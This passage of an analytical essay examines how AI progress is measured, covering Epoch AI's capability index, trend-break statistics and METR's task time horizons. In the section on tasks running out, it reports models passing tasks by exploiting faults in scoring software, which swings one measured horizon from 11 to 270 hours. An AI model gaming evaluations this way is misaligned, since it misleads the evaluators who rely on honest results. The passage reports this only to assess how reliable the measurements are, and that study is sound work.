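If we set the older test's difficulty at 0 and its discrimination at 1, Model A's 27% is a log-odds of −1, so its ability is −1. Model B's 88% gives it an ability of 2. If the newer test also has a discrimination of 1, Model B's 27% on it puts the test's difficulty one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C's 73% puts C one unit above that difficulty, at 4. C is therefore five units more able than A, although they have no test in common.

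This result depends on the assumed discrimination. If the newer test's discrimination were 0.5, the same scores would put its difficulty at 4 and Model C's ability at 6, so C's lead over B would double from two units to four. Giving Model C the older test wouldn't reliably show which value is right, because its predicted score is 98.2% under the original assumption and 99.8% under the new one, and a few faulty questions would hide that difference. The problem is smaller when many models link each pair of tests, but it remains at the top of the scale, where the hardest tests have few good scores.

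Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved the same problem for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They used 1,324 scores, at least four for each model, and chose the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute data, so nothing in the method forces the fairly steady rise of the frontier in their results.

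The scores alone don't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions would stay the same if you added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you doubled all of these values and halved the discriminations. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test from the previous section, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The ECI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

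The formula also gives each model a single ability, although real models are better at some things than others. This simplification works reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula's predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average, rising to 81% for benchmarks with more than 40. The errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Changing the mix of tests could therefore raise one company's models by a point or two and lower another's.

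### Whether the method would notice a speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In a typical run, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks. The models' abilities rose at a constant rate until a chosen date and at double that rate afterwards, while the difficulty of new tests kept rising at the old rate. They gave each model a random quarter of the tests and added random noise. They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the resulting frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

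With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two or three months if all models had sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. An eightfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

False alarms are the bigger problem. When the researchers generated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there were a 20% chance that progress had doubled its pace in some period, and the method caught every real doubling, false alarms would occur in 38% of the remaining 80% of cases, or about 30% of all cases. An alarm would then raise the chance of a real doubling from 20% to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend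 using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

On the real data, the same procedure placed a bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 units per year after. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the procedure's twofold threshold, so it would not have been flagged.

### The bend in April 2024

In a separate analysis of this bend, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and forward to December 2025. The analysis covered 149 models, 17 of which had set a new record. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. The figures from Ho and colleagues convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year. Both results come from the same method and largely the same test scores, so we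 should expect them to be close and shouldn't count them as two separate findings.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has extra parameters. The researchers therefore compared the two on AIC and BIC, standard measures that combine closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. They converted the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as probable if the trend had a bend as if it had none. When they resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

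This is good evidence of a speed-up, but 17 data points are too few to estimate its size or timing precisely. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The researchers also didn't compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, in which the rate rises continuously rather than changing at a particular date.

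They also warned against relying on point estimates from before 2023, a period with far fewer available scores, so the ECI can't be used to tell whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was unusually large. GPT-3 is too old for even the extended index. The nearest substitute is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It scored 105 in January 2022, and GPT-4 scored 126 fourteen months later. But InstructGPT's interval runs from 80 to 112 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133, so the real gap could be anywhere from about 3 points to more than 50.

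### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested a wider range of trend shapes on more than one kind of data. Using one line for reasoning models and another for non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures. How strong this evidence is depends on the details of the test.

One of the four measures was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 by adding a GPT-3.5 score. Another was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The researchers built the other two. Their Combined Math Index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the mock AIME and a collection of contest results called MathArena. It applies the formula above to single questions, while the ECI uses only each model's average score on a whole benchmark. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

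On each measure the researchers fitted eight curves, where *y* is the measure and *t* is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two unconnected lines | One rate for each kind of model |
| Line with at most one bend | Chosen by BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
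| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises towards a constant percentage growth |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which repeatedly checks them against later data, as described in the first section. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2025 for WeirdML V2. They looked at errors over several horizons but chose six months as the main one in advance, which kept them from choosing it based on the results.

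They also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record at release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other two assigned a value to every day, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a line from each record to the next. Companies have been releasing models more often, and counting each release as one data point can make that look like faster progress. The daily versions guard against this error. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

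Finally, the researchers dropped single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The order of the accelerating curves often did, so the study can't establish whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2030, though they barely differ over six months.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Epoch's researchers suggested this might be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent RL training has not concentrated on work under such tight limits. If they are right, the speed-up depends partly on letting models think, try things and use tools at length. But the result may also mean very little, since WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and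 a real bend could easily go undetected.

The agreement among the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them share many of their questions. The ECI already includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME. Ho and colleagues did not include METR's tasks in the benchmarks they combined, so the time horizon is the closest to a separate check.

### A jump and a faster rate

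Two unconnected lines can show both a sudden jump and a change in rate. A single smooth curve can only bend gradually, and a line with one bend can change its rate but can't jump. If reasoning models had brought only a one-off gain, the second line would run parallel to the first at a higher level, and if they had brought only a faster rate, it would start where the first line ended and climb more steeply. The figures behind Epoch AI's September 2026 update show that the fitted lines match neither pattern.

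In that update, the frontier for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year and the frontier for reasoning models by about 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the non-reasoning line is at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the non-reasoning line, if extended, would have reached only about 144. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for more than 13.

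These two lines and the bend in April 2024 probably describe the same change, although the bend came five months before the first reasoning model and its interval ends in August. The analysis that found the bend required the two parts of the line to meet. A connected line can't jump in September, so it has to start climbing earlier to be high enough by then. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other in early February 2024, so a jump in September followed by faster growth would produce a bend in roughly the spring of 2024.

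When o1-mini came out, people could not have been sure that the trend had changed. It scored 136.6, and the previous record was 130.0. But even with hindsight, the 90% range for the next record on the non-reasoning trend was about 127 to 138 that week, so o1-mini's score was within the normal scatter. Three months later, the full version of o1 scored 142.7, which was above the range even though its upper end had risen to about 139.

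Reasoning models may not have been the whole cause, because progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. In the same data, non-reasoning models hardly improved in the year after GPT-4, going from its score of 126.2 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months they gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a year almost as fast as the reasoning trend. Part of this difference may come from an error in GPT-4's score, since the June 2023 version scored only 121.9 and OpenAI is unlikely to have made the model that much worse in three months. But if GPT-4's true level were 122, the gains would still be about 5 points in the first year and 11 in the second.

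The labels are also rough. The September update counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the split is close to a split by date. Epoch AI noted that several changes arrived within a few months, including heavier use of RL, more computation spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. The index can show that the trend changed around then, but not how much each of these changes contributed.

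### From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2

In the 23 October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at the top of the index with 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174.

| Step | Gain on the ECI | Time | Points per year |
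|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 points | 29 months | 10 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 points | 15 months | 19 |

The frontier gained the same number of points in about half the time. The scores come from different editions of the index, September 2026 for GPT-4 and November for Fable 5.2, but even large errors would not change the result. If GPT-4's true score were at either end of its 90% interval, the first step would have averaged between 8 and 12 points a year, still far below 19.

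On the ECI, progress clearly sped up before GPT-5 came out, starting with o1-mini. Of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the frontier gained fewer than 4 in the first 18 months and 20 in the last 11. The time-horizon comparison in the previous section could not show whether progress had sped up between those two models.

It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up again. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026, predicts a score of about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above the trend, at the upper edge of the range. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached 174 around mid-April 2027, so the model is about five months ahead. GPT-6 Astra was also above the trend in September, by nearly 4 points, but well inside the range for that month.

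Measurement error probably doesn't explain the record. Shortly before the release, Epoch AI switched its scoring to a Bayesian method that estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. With it, Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which had been 3 points behind it in October. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 5 points. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

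A run of strong results can end without changing the trend. From June to November 2026 the frontier rose by about 11.5 points, twice what the trend predicted for five months. It had risen by 12.7 points in the five months up to o1's release in December 2024, then gained only 2 points in the next three and a half months. From o1 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it averaged 13 points a year. If the next few releases fall short of 174, or pass it only slightly by the spring, Fable 5.2 will look like another model that reached its score early while the trend stayed the same. Several more results 6 or more points above the trend line would be much better evidence of a new rate.

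Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it adds tests or results, so a model's score can change long after its release. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 in the edition used for the April 2024 analysis, at 152.9 to 152.0, but behind it in the September 2026 edition, at 151.7 to 153.3. Differences of a point or two between models from different editions are therefore meaningless. Anthropic's own index, the AECI, includes other tests and unreleased models, and its points are not equivalent to ECI points.

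### Mathematics, code and the choice of tests

The most serious doubt about the speed-up is that progress may have accelerated much less on tasks without a clear right answer. Epoch AI pointed out that all three accelerating measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to RL, and developers have focused their training on them.

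The way the index works could make this worse, because the top scores now depend on different tests than they did in 2022. Tests of common sense and reading comprehension still separated the best models then, but top models now score so high that these tests add almost nothing to estimates of the best models' ability. The tests that remain hard now determine the top scores, and developers may be training directly for the skills they test. No one has measured how much of the bend comes from this shift.

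In the first of two checks, Ho and colleagues removed random subsets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the frontier's average growth. The median result was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The average pace therefore doesn't depend on a handful of tests. But the collection leans towards mathematics, and removing tests at random usually leaves that lean in place, so this check does little to test the objection.

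The researchers also checked whether models look better on the tests that developers care about. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar. Models' measured ability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, which is about 3 ECI points or, they estimate, a sixth of a year of progress. When they sorted the tests into two groups at random, gaps of that size were fairly common, and the average p-value was 0.22.

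This is evidence against the idea that companies have inflated their results by tuning models to particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against the broader worry about inflated results, because a company that trains its models on programming in general will raise their scores on coding tests it has never mentioned in public as well as on those it has. And with 19 tests, a modest effect could exist without reaching statistical significance.

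A related objection is that people write new tests in response to the latest models. This makes raw scores confusing, but the ECI handles it fairly well because it estimates each test's difficulty along with everything else. It is less reliable for very new tests, on which nearly every model scores close to zero. The S-curve is so flat at the bottom that these scores are a poor measure of the test's difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. The first models to do well on such tests could then be rated too highly until more results correct the estimate. This is another reason to treat the newest score on the index as provisional.

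The index also depends on how Epoch AI divides the material into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. Using the results of individual questions would solve this, but for many benchmarks only averages are available.

### Whether an ECI point has a constant size

The first section's objection that ability has no natural units also applies to the ECI, because the S-shaped curve in its formula is a choice. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler shape, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stops. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. We therefore can't determine from the test results which curve is right, even though the two can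 space the strongest and weakest models differently.

Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark. A gain of a few ECI points can raise the expected score a lot on a benchmark with a steep curve but barely change it on one with a shallow curve.

The timing of new records doesn't depend on the scale's units. After GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, no model beat it for eleven and a half months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set new records, and the longest wait between them was three and a half months. But companies also released models more often, and frequent small steps can add up to the same pace as rare large ones.

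Comparing the ECI's spacing with that of a scale made from different tasks gives better support. If the index had stretched the top of its range, the best models would look too far apart on it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their ability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both, and then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The two scales could share a distortion, and taking the logarithm of the time horizon is a convention. But time horizons are measured in minutes and hours of human work, so gains on that scale, at least, have a concrete meaning.

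## How long a task AI systems can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, because most people have a fair idea of what an hour of skilled work is, while index points mean little outside the index. METR has kept the results up to date, and its chart of them is probably the best-known picture of the pace of AI progress. Task lengths on the chart grow much faster from 2024 than before. Most of this acceleration seems real, but some of it comes from the tasks METR chose and the curve it fitted to them.

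### From working time to a time horizon

METR first has people with the relevant expertise do each task and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

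log-odds of success = *β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Suppose a model has these results.

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 3 |
| 1 hour | 73% | 1 |
| 4 hours | 27% | −1 |
| 16 hours | 5% | −3 |

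Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 1, so *β* is 1. The log-odds reach zero, which means 50% success, one doubling above an hour, so the 50% time horizon is 2 hours. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 doublings shorter:

120 minutes / 2^1.39 ≈ 46 minutes

The two-hour figure is how long the tasks take a person. The model may need only minutes, and it will fail about half of the tasks of that length.

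METR combined three benchmarks because no single one was both easy enough for GPT-2, released in 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set has 66 small steps in software work that each take people between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest tasks are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

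METR's own summary of its research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), notes that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one error ruins the task, it will complete about half of all 69-step tasks. At an error rate of 0.5%, it will complete about half of all 138-step tasks. In this simplified case, halving the error rate at regular intervals would double the time horizon at the same intervals.

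### The record since GPT-3

In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because testing them would have required large changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The long series therefore combines results from different suites.

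| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | about 9 seconds | – | 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – | 2025 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | January 2026 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | January 2026 |
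| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours | – | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – | November 2026 |

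The 9-second figure for GPT-3 is derived from the old estimates, in which GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew about 16,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly 14 doublings in 75 months, or one every 5.4 months on average. An error of a factor of two at either end would change this average by less than half a month, so the long-run pace is fairly certain despite the uncertainty in the individual values.

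Progress from one model to the next is much less certain. The journalist Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If the time horizon normally doubles every 131 days, Opus 4.6 arrived about ten weeks ahead of trend. But the interval around its estimate starts at 5 hours, below the roughly 6 hours estimated for GPT-5.2, so the result is compatible with either a jump or no progress in those two months.

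### Why the doubling time is seven months or three

People quote very different doubling times from the same chart. The most familiar, about seven months, comes from the 2025 paper. METR's January revision lets readers compare doubling times from several start dates on both task suites.

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old values for models before 2023 |
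| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the disagreement comes from the start date. On the 2025 suite, dropping the models from before 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Changing the suite then shortens it to 89. The differences are larger when expressed as annual growth. The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at a doubling time of 196 days, about 10-fold at 109 days, and about 17-fold at 89 days.

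The new task suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. Estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR re-tested fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. On the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times that of the first GPT-4, up from 25 times on the old ones, so the doubling time between the two models falls from 6.2 months to about 4.9. Without a new result for GPT-3, we can't tell whether the doubling time from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have changed as much.

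METR thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall. Still, a reasonable change to the tasks altered the estimated rate since 2023 by about a quarter, and nobody has a definition of "tasks in general" that would show which rate is right.

The change of task suite probably affected the estimated rate since 2023. The new estimate lies within the old one's interval, but METR's intervals allow for a completely new draw of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Noise alone should therefore make the two estimates differ by less than the interval allows.

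The 89-day figure needs extra caution because it is based on the fewest models and METR published no interval for it. People also singled out 2024 after seeing the trend steepen there. Measuring a noisy series from the point where it starts to climb steeply will usually overstate its pace.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing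 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

### What could have caused the break in 2024

The best models crossed Fithian's flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, just when the trend seems to bend. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o reached only 5 minutes fourteen months later. By December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o, o1 had reached about 40 minutes, an increase of three doublings. Models improving at a steady pace would also have risen quickly on METR's chart through that stretch, so the leap in 2024 was probably smaller than it looks.

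The speed-up seems real and not just an effect of the flat stretch, because progress did not slow again once models passed 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, mostly below the flat stretch, it doubled every 6.4 months. However, this comparison relies on the suite's long tasks, which are its weakest part.

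The bend also appears on METR's old task suite, where the doubling time is shorter when the early models are left out, so the new tasks can't have created it either.

Reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain the steeper line, since o1 was the first reasoning model and its time horizon was eight times GPT-4o's. Some models on that line came out before o1, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which was not a reasoning model. These earlier models are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because a connected line fitted to a sudden jump starts bending before the jump (as with the ECI), and because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate is so uncertain that its interval overlaps heavily with GPT-4's.

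RL could explain both kinds of model. Developers can reward a model for writing code that passes tests without first training it to reason at length, so RL may have been improving coding models before o1 appeared. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, which makes them close to ideal for this kind of training. There is also some evidence against the main alternative explanation, better pre-training. Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of pre-training quality published by OpenAI differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that most of the gain came from later training. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. Developers haven't published enough about when they adopted each method for outsiders to date the change.

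More computation at the time of use probably contributed too, but METR's chart, like the ECI, can't separate its effect from that of the new training. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits recent gains partly to the software around the models, such as code interpreters and harnesses. METR's January revision includes a small test of this, because METR also switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes with one and 57 with the other, and o3 scored 116 and 119, so an ordinary change of harness made almost no difference to these models. Software built for one particular model can make a much larger difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

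On this evidence, the most likely cause is reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together, though how much each contributed is unknown. It would be hard to reach a better explanation without the developers' own records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, separately tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete. Its trend also steepened, and later models exceeded even the steeper trend. Because the institute uses its own tasks, this is useful evidence of a speed-up outside METR's suite. But software can usually check whether a cyber attack has worked, so the results provide little evidence about work that is harder to score.

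### Success half the time

Marcus's main complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed half their tasks, and the time horizon at 80% is far shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5 at both success rates, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5. All these figures come from the 2025 suite.

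| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes |

In these seven months the 50% time horizon tripled, doubling about every four months. The 80% horizon grew by about a third, and at that rate would double in about sixteen months. Someone who needed dependable work from these systems would have seen very little of the rapid progress on the main chart.

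Seven months is a short period, though, and the estimates are noisy. The two measures have grown at similar rates over the whole series. Witkin acknowledges this in *Against the METR graph*, an otherwise hostile review. If that continues, the choice of 50% or 80% affects how capable a model seems at any date but not how fast models seem to be improving. The results from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 are a reason to keep checking whether the two rates stay similar.

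### Where the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running short of them. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

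The estimates then become unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons imply a *β* of about 0.4, a much shallower curve than in the example above. Suppose that a model has the same *β* and that all 31 long tasks take people eight hours. If it succeeds on 60% of them, its time horizon is about 16 hours, but if it succeeds on 70%, its time horizon is about 35 hours. Three extra successes more than double the estimate, and success on some of these tasks may depend on a quirk in the instructions or the scoring.

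This is why METR treats values above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, described as the upper edge of the range. Marcus replied that the suite still had plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95% success. He is right that higher thresholds postpone the problem, but they don't help measure the 50% trend, and a 95% horizon would depend heavily on a few odd failures on easy tasks.

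METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and estimated how long people would take on the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models' time horizons will be too long and the doubling time since 2024 too short. An equal percentage error on every task would raise or lower all the time horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged.

Cheating can change the measured time horizon even more. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring software instead of doing the work. In January, METR removed or changed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. The time horizon it later measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, if they counted as successes.

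Cheating on a minority of tasks can produce a gap this large. With a *β* of 0.4, raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 86% would increase the time horizon from 11 hours to 270. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Neither number is a sound basis for judging whether progress sped up in 2026.

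### Neat tasks and the people who did them

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin lists differences that METR itself had described: software scores every task automatically, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. To measure this, METR gave tasks a messiness score out of 16. According to Second Thoughts, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its more and less messy tasks, but that is reassuring only for tasks within this narrow range of messiness.

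How long a task takes people is also a doubtful guide to how hard it is for AI across different kinds of work. Second Thoughts pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often handle a 50-minute programming task but almost completely failed at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people solve in a few minutes. GPT-6 Astra now scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which shows that performance on a skill outside METR's suite can stay near zero for years and then improve much faster than the trend on METR's chart.

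Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased group of people drawn from its own network. This could make every task look longer or shorter than it would be for a typical professional. The bias affects the estimated pace of progress only if it changes with task length. It may well do so, because a newcomer to a codebase may lose an hour finding their way around on a long task and almost no time on a short one.

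### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its chart because models had become too capable for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated publicly available models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The update includes a new index, which METR calls the MCI, alongside the time horizons. It also adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

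On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information and reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This is between the January estimates of 131 days, based on the trend since 2023, and 89 days, based on the trend since 2024. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, thirteen months later, had one of about 40 hours. That increase implies a similar doubling time of 3.7 months, though the two values come from different task suites.

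Progress since 2024 therefore looks steady, and faster than before. These figures show no clear sign of a second speed-up in 2026, although the change of suite could easily obscure a modest one.

The results were much weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Clearing that bar presumably doesn't require a design to be useful to METR's staff.

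METR had started moving towards such tasks before the update. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, an AI research competition. In another, the model assessed a set of conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

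Capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because good tasks are now so expensive. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 30 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 90 weeks of expert work. At the current pace, doubling the length of the tasks in a suite keeps it useful for only about 3.6 months more. Open-ended tasks are also hard to score because experts must judge every answer and may disagree. Nobody yet knows whether progress on these hard-to-verify tasks has been steady, faster or slower, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish.

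### The same measure on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough equivalent for work inside the company, estimating how often agents complete real research tasks on their own.

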